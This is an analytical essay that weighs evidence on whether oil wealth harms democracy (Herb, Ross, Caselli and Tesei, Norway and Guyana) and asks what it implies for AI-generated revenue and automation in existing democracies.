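Michael Herb, who studies the Gulf monarchies at Georgia State University, had raised a different objection a few years earlier. Most studies of oil and democracy control for income, so they compare an oil state with countries that are equally rich for other reasons. But many oil states would be poor without their oil, and poor countries tend to be less democratic. The right comparison is with the poorer country the oil state would otherwise have been.

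Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose an oil state has an income of $20,000 per head and a Polity score of 40. Countries without oil at that income have an average score of 80, so the oil state seems to have lost 40 points. But without oil its income would be $5,000, and countries at that level have an average score of 45, so the loss is only 5 points.

In *No Representation without Taxation?* (2005), Herb used data from several regions and measured oil wealth by how much governments relied on it for revenue. He estimated how much poorer each resource-dependent country would be without its resource sector, and then how democratic it would be at that lower income. He found no consistent support for the claim that rents have a net negative effect on democracy. A country's democracy score was strongly correlated with its neighbors' scores.

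This method has the advantage of assuming only that the country would have been poorer without oil, and that being poorer would have made democracy less likely. It does not require oil income to build a skilled, politically confident population the way ordinary growth might.

That lower income is hard to estimate, though. Herb subtracts the oil sector and leaves the rest of the economy as it is, but a country without oil might have developed other industries. In that case, his estimate of its income is too low and he understates the harm that oil did. His estimate could also be too high, because much of the building and trade in an oil state depends on oil money. The result about neighbours is ambiguous too, because in a region like the Gulf, oil may have made the neighbours autocratic as well. A calculation that attributes this to the region will miss part of oil's effect.

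Another objection is that the method ignores change over time. It uses differences between countries to estimate what a country would have been like without oil, and does not check whether that country's politics changed after the oil money began. Two countries with the same estimated income get similar predictions, even if one had a parliament before oil and the other was ruled by a sultan.

Yu-Ming Liou and Paul Musgrave addressed this problem in a 2014 study that Herb praises. They examined seven countries that became heavily dependent on oil money after the 1973 price rise. For each country, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the shock, and used that mix as the counterfactual for the years after. Algeria fitted the curse, but Ecuador and Nigeria did not fit it neatly. Liou and Musgrave concluded that similar countries had reacted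 to the shock in different ways.

By 2017 Herb had come to doubt that a single average effect was very useful. He argued that oil money reaches countries with nothing else in common and affects them through many different mechanisms, some of which favour democracy. Penicillin, by contrast, works in much the same way on most patients, so its average effect is useful even to someone who doesn't know how it works. There are also fewer than 200 countries to study, and only three or four have had rents on Kuwait's scale. He also criticized measures like fiscal reliance, which he had used in 2005, because they reflect poverty as much as rents.

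### Whether taxation still leads to representation

Herb had also questioned the historical argument behind the rentier theory, that rulers who need taxes must grant representation. In *Taxation and Representation* (2003), he argued that early European assemblies gained power because they helped to collect taxes. Monarchs had few officials of their own, and nobles and townsmen who agreed to a tax in an assembly could then help to raise it at home, which made consulting them worthwhile. Modern parliaments vote on taxes but do not collect them, and a modern autocrat has a tax office to collect them instead. If Herb is right, a Gulf ruler who ran out of oil could start taxing people without sharing power with a parliament.

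Boucoyannis (2015) also disputes the standard history, arguing that representation arose where states were already strong, not because rulers were short of money. Her argument is hard to reconcile with Herb's account, in which weak monarchs bargained for help. But both accounts suggest that a need for revenue was not enough to produce a parliament, even in Europe.

Ross tested the modern link directly in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004). He distinguished the idea that citizens might demand a say whenever taxes are high from the idea that they might do so only when they pay a lot compared with what the government provides. He found no support for the first, but countries tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to government services.

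Ross's result is evidence that taxes can create pressure for democracy even when parliaments have no part in collecting them. Herb's argument concerns what a ruler gains by consulting an assembly, not what citizens will tolerate, so an autocrat with an efficient tax office could still face a revolt over poor value for money. Ross's result also fits the rentier theory, because oil lets a ruler provide services that citizens haven't paid for. But it is only a correlation, and an economic crisis can force a government to raise taxes and cut services while weakening it in other ways, so the crisis itself may bring the regime down.

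Kuwait shows that a parliament can have real influence even where citizens pay almost no tax. Herb describes how its elected National Assembly was strong enough to shape economic policy for decades. Most citizens lived on government salaries paid from oil, so they had little reason to support private business, which paid hardly any tax and mostly employed foreigners. In the neighbouring United Arab Emirates, where citizens had little say, the ruling family and other large investors brought in cheap foreign labour and built a more varied economy. Both countries had plenty of oil, so oil cannot explain why only one of them had a strong assembly. In January 2006 the Kuwaiti assembly voted to remove an emir who was too ill to rule. But a later emir dissolved the assembly in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

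## What the oil evidence can and cannot say about AI in existing democracies

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic. But the United States and several other countries that lead in AI are already democracies, so the more relevant question for them is whether a windfall can destroy an existing democracy. Three statistical studies suggest that it usually doesn't. However, they include few democracies that relied on resources as heavily as Drago and Laine, in The Intelligence Curse, expect states to rely on AI.

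### Three studies of windfalls in democracies

Wiens, Poast and Clark argue in *The Political Resource Curse* that the theory should apply only to countries that are not yet democratic. Oil money helps rulers avoid or suppress pressure for reform. If voters, courts and a free press can already hold leaders to account, the money comes too late to stop those institutions from forming, and leaders can't freely spend it on patronage or police.

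To test this, they used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and classed each country in each year as either a democracy or an autocracy. They estimated how a country's chance of being a democracy depended on which it had been the year before and on its oil income as a share of GDP, the size of its economy. They let oil have a different effect in each kind of country:

autocracy: change in log-odds of democracy = −6.56 × change in oil's share of GDP

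democracy: change in log-odds of democracy = (−6.56 + 5.94) × change in oil's share = −0.62 × change in oil's share

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If oil income rises from 10 to 20 per cent of GDP, an autocracy's odds of being democratic the next year fall by nearly half. A democracy's odds of remaining one fall by about 6 per cent, which would lower a 98 per cent chance of surviving the year to 97.9 per cent. Wiens and colleagues could not distinguish the small effect on democracies from zero.

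Their data are still consistent with some harm. A rough calculation from their standard errors gives a range of about −3.5 to +2.2 for the effect in democracies. At the low end, the same rise in oil income would cut a democracy's chance of surviving 20 years from 67 to 57 per cent. The countries they class as highly dependent on resources are also all autocracies, so they extrapolate their estimate for a highly dependent democracy from democracies that depend on resources much less.

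They did not use country fixed effects, because the method would have dropped the 83 countries that never changed between autocracy and democracy. Their results may therefore reflect lasting differences between countries, such as those between Saudi Arabia and Denmark.

Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, reduced this problem by comparing each country with itself as the world price of its main export changed. They followed 131 countries from 1962 to 2009, including 30 whose main export was oil and 11 whose main export was coffee. Tesei also worked on the 2012 study that found that oil exporters became more democratic after price rises, but it did not separate democracies from autocracies.

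Price changes had no clear effect in democracies. The estimates are fairly precise. If prices grew by 10 per cent a year, a democracy's Polity score would probably change by less than a third of a point a year in either direction. Higher prices made autocracies more autocratic, but mostly the weaker ones. Entrenched autocracies such as Saudi Arabia hardly changed.

Caselli and Tesei report that a 10 per cent price rise eventually lowers a weak autocracy's score by about 8 points, from a starting score of 40 out of 100. This looks too high for a single price rise, because the score in their model responds to how fast the price is growing. The score would fall by 8 points only if the price kept growing by 10 per cent every year. Their coefficients imply that a single 10 per cent rise lowers the score by only about half a point.

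In Caselli and Tesei's theory of why windfalls leave democracies unaffected, a government weighs the effort of holding on to power unfairly against the future revenue it would control. If revenue is low, the effort isn't worthwhile and the country remains democratic, so a small windfall changes nothing. Once revenue passes some threshold, the government starts to buy votes or repress its opponents. The threshold is higher where citizens resist abuses of power, which is how Caselli and Tesei explain why Norway has remained democratic despite its oil revenue. A democracy could therefore withstand many ordinary price rises and still fail after a much larger windfall. Their data on ordinary price changes cannot show where the threshold lies, or whether AI revenue would exceed it.

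Drago and Laine rely on a different study, Masi and Ricciuti's *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (2019), which they cite as evidence that most states become less democratic after discovering oil, but that states with fairly strong democracies do not. Masi and Ricciuti used synthetic controls, the method that Liou and Musgrave used for the 1973 price shock, and obtained usable comparisons for 12 developing countries. Six suffered a lasting loss of democracy. India and Colombia, the only two that had been highly democratic beforehand, showed no significant effect.

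India and Colombia are only two cases, and neither was an oil state. In the years before the event that Masi and Ricciuti studied, resource rents were about 2 per cent of GDP in India and 7 per cent in Colombia, compared with 40 per cent in the Republic of Congo. The event in their main test was the year in which oil discoveries peaked, not the first discovery. They treat the peak as a sign that the resource may shrink and that rulers will guard what remains. The study is therefore weak evidence about how a democracy copes with sudden new wealth.

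### Norway and Guyana

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that escaped the curse, but Masi and Ricciuti's sample does not include it. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that before Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had little corruption, reliable courts and an active press. Its savings fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen.

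Norway is proof that a democracy can survive large oil revenues, but we can't tell from Norway alone which of its advantages mattered. Comparing it with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a mineral-rich but extremely poor country that Drago and Laine also discuss, wouldn't tell us either, because the two countries differ in so many ways.

Guyana is a harder test because its democracy was fragile when oil revenue arrived. ExxonMobil found oil off the country's coast in 2015, and production began in late 2019. Income per head has since tripled. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) reports that oil now provides more than 37 per cent of government revenue, a larger share than Drago and Laine give for Norway.

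At first, Guyana seemed to follow the theory. Oil money was about to arrive, which gave President David Granger an obvious reason to stay in office. In December 2018 his government lost a confidence motion by one vote. The constitution required an election within 90 days, but the government delayed it until March 2020. The opposition won, and people aligned with the government tried to alter the count in the largest district. Granger conceded only after five months of foreign pressure and a ruling by the Caribbean Court of Justice.

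Swenson and Schmoll think Guyana would have had this crisis even without the oil. A former auditor general told them that "oil or no oil, the problem would have been the same." Most voters choose parties along ethnic lines, and the presidency goes to whichever list wins the most votes, so the losing side gets very little. Granger's party had also rigged elections decades before anyone found the oil.

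They also found little evidence that the government was using oil money to buy support or repress opponents. Public employment rose only from 22 to 23 per cent of the workforce between late 2017 and early 2021, and police spending grew more slowly than the total budget.

These signs are weaker than they appear. The employment figures end little more than a year after production began. The national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, so police spending could have grown a great deal even as its share of the budget fell. Swenson and Schmoll call their findings tentative. Most of their evidence on motives comes from 11 interviews, and some interviewees thought oil might have added to the temptation to stay in office. Guyana shows that a democracy can survive the first years of an enormous windfall, but it is too early to know what decades of oil money will do.

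### Who would receive the money from AI

ExxonMobil and its partners, rather than the government, produce Guyana's oil, and they received about 85 per cent of the project's revenue through 2021. AI could lead to a similar arrangement. Drago and Laine expect private companies to earn the rents from AI and governments to rely on corporate taxes, which supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022.

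In the oil states where researchers have found the clearest signs of a curse, the rents had moved from foreign companies to governments by the end of the 1970s. A ruler who controls the oil can ignore both taxpayers and companies. A government that depends on taxes from a few AI companies may not need ordinary taxpayers, but it still needs those companies to stay and to pay, so they might gain the political influence that the public loses. In Guyana, successive governments have refused to reopen an oil contract that many people consider too generous, because they fear putting off investors.

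The benefit that Dunning found in oil depends on public oil money replacing taxes on the rich. Dunning was not writing about AI, but his reasoning suggests that AI could have the opposite effect if the rich own it.

In the earlier example of the very unequal country, voters would take 100 from the elite in taxes, and a public rent of 60 reduced the elite's gain from a coup to 70. If the elite instead owned AI that earned the same 60, and voters took half of it in tax, the elite would pay 130 in total. Its gain from a coup would then be 130, so AI would have given it more reason to oppose democracy.

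In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from research on how democracies began. If automation increases inequality, the rich have more to lose from redistribution and so more reason to resist it. If they block it, inequality grows further.

Von Knebel also considers whether the wealth can move abroad. Owners who can leave have less to fear from voters, because a government that taxes them too heavily will drive them away. Oil reserves cannot be moved, and AI may be only partly mobile. A data centre is hard to move, but a company may be able to move its software and profits. The easier it is to move these, the less revenue the government can raise from AI and the less it will resemble a rentier state.

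State ownership would restore the conditions for the benefit Dunning describes, unless the rent was very large compared with private wealth. But it would also give the government the independent income that rentier theorists warn about, and a president might want to keep control of it, as Chávez did with Venezuela's oil.

Another political danger of private ownership is that voters who think companies are keeping too much of the country's wealth may turn to leaders with little commitment to democracy. In Guyana's 2025 election, a new party led by a businessman under US sanctions came second, helped by anger about the ExxonMobil contract and by its promises to get more oil money to ordinary people.

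### Soldiers, officials and workers

The oil debate is largely about taxes, but governments also depend on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Even regimes that committed terrible crimes needed people to run them. This need gave those people some influence and helped bring down regimes that failed to meet basic needs.

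Von Knebel finds that past elites had a reason to share power because they needed soldiers for mass armies, taxes to pay for wars and educated workers for industry. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, which fits the idea that governments offered the vote in return for military service. AI could reduce the need for soldiers, taxes and educated workers.

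Herb may be right that modern rulers can collect taxes without sharing power. Even so, people could lose influence if a government no longer needed them as soldiers or workers, and the skeptics' case against the link between taxation and representation doesn't rule this out.

But the history von Knebel describes is mostly about why elites first extended the vote. It doesn't show that they would take it away once the original reason had gone. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither restricted the vote as a result. But both still needed military volunteers and civilian workers, so they lost only part of one of the three needs.

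Oil states have not lost these needs either. The table compares them with a hypothetical state in which machines can do all the work.

| What a government needs people for | Oil state | Fully automated state |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue from wages | Very little | None |
| Work in the main industry | A few workers, often foreigners | None |
| Running government offices | Many officials | None |
| Army and police | Many soldiers and police | None |
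| Winning elections, if it holds them | Voters | Voters |

A regime that needs soldiers can fall if they won't fight for it. The shah of Iran had enormous oil revenue and a large army, but his government collapsed in February 1979 after the commanders declared the army neutral. A ruler with reliable automated weapons would not depend on soldiers' willingness to fight.

No result from oil can test full automation, because oil governments still need many people to staff their offices and armies. If the skeptics are right that oil does not harm democracy, that need may be the reason. If defenders of the resource curse are right that oil blocks democratic transitions, they have shown what happens when rulers lose one reason to listen to the public, but they can only guess what would happen if rulers lost all of them. The oil evidence is more useful for a period of partial automation, in which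 AI companies supply much of the government revenue but people still staff the offices and the army.

### Why Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil

Drago and Laine accept that strong democracies can escape the curse, and think democracy is probably necessary to do so. But they think few states could follow Norway, because few are as democratic and well run. They also give several reasons to expect AI to be more dangerous than oil.

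One difference between oil and AI is that AI will not run out. Governments that expect their oil income to end have a reason to develop other industries and educate workers for them. Drago and Laine point to Saudi Arabia's plan to diversify its economy, which has coincided with attempts to reform its treatment of women. A government with income from AI would have much less reason to invest in other industries or in education.

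They are probably right about the technology, but the rent could still disappear. An oil producer earns a rent because cheap oil is scarce. If many companies can offer equally good AI, competition will push the price down towards the cost of running it, and most of the benefit will go to customers. The government would then have less profit to tax. However, Drago and Laine expect owners of land, energy and computer chips to keep earning large incomes, so a government might tax those instead, and its revenue would still not depend on ordinary people's work.

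Another reason is that AI may make revolt much harder. Eibl and Hertog found that oil rulers provided welfare when they feared a mass movement, as in Oman. Drago and Laine reply that such a ruler still has no economic reason to invest in people and can return to repression once the danger has passed. They also expect AI surveillance to detect nearly all serious threats and cheap autonomous drones to defeat armed uprisings.

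Oman is some evidence against the claim that concessions do not last, since Qaboos ruled for almost fifty years after he began building schools. But he needed people to staff his army and government throughout that time. Von Knebel says autonomous weapons might also spread to groups outside the state. Rulers would then still have reason to fear the public, but many more people would have dangerous weapons.

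Drago and Laine also worry that a country that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind one that let the companies reinvest the money. Norway could save its oil revenue without this risk because a rival's oil would not become more powerful in the meantime.

The argument about revolt applies most directly to autocracies. Citizens of a democracy can remove a government by voting, so a leader who wanted to escape their control would first need other people's help to cancel or rig an election. In Guyana, a court and foreign governments helped defeat such an attempt. Elsewhere, officials might refuse to falsify the count, or soldiers might refuse to fire on protesters. If obedient AI replaced those officials and soldiers, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate. No study of oil has measured this danger, because oil money has never replaced the people who carry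 out a government's orders.

All of these arguments depend on humans still controlling the AI, which Drago and Laine expect "at least for a while." AI that can do every job in an economy can also do the dangerous ones, including designing and making weapons. Whether anyone can control such systems may matter sooner than whether governments still have a reason to look after their citizens, and the history of oil provides no evidence on whether AI can be controlled.
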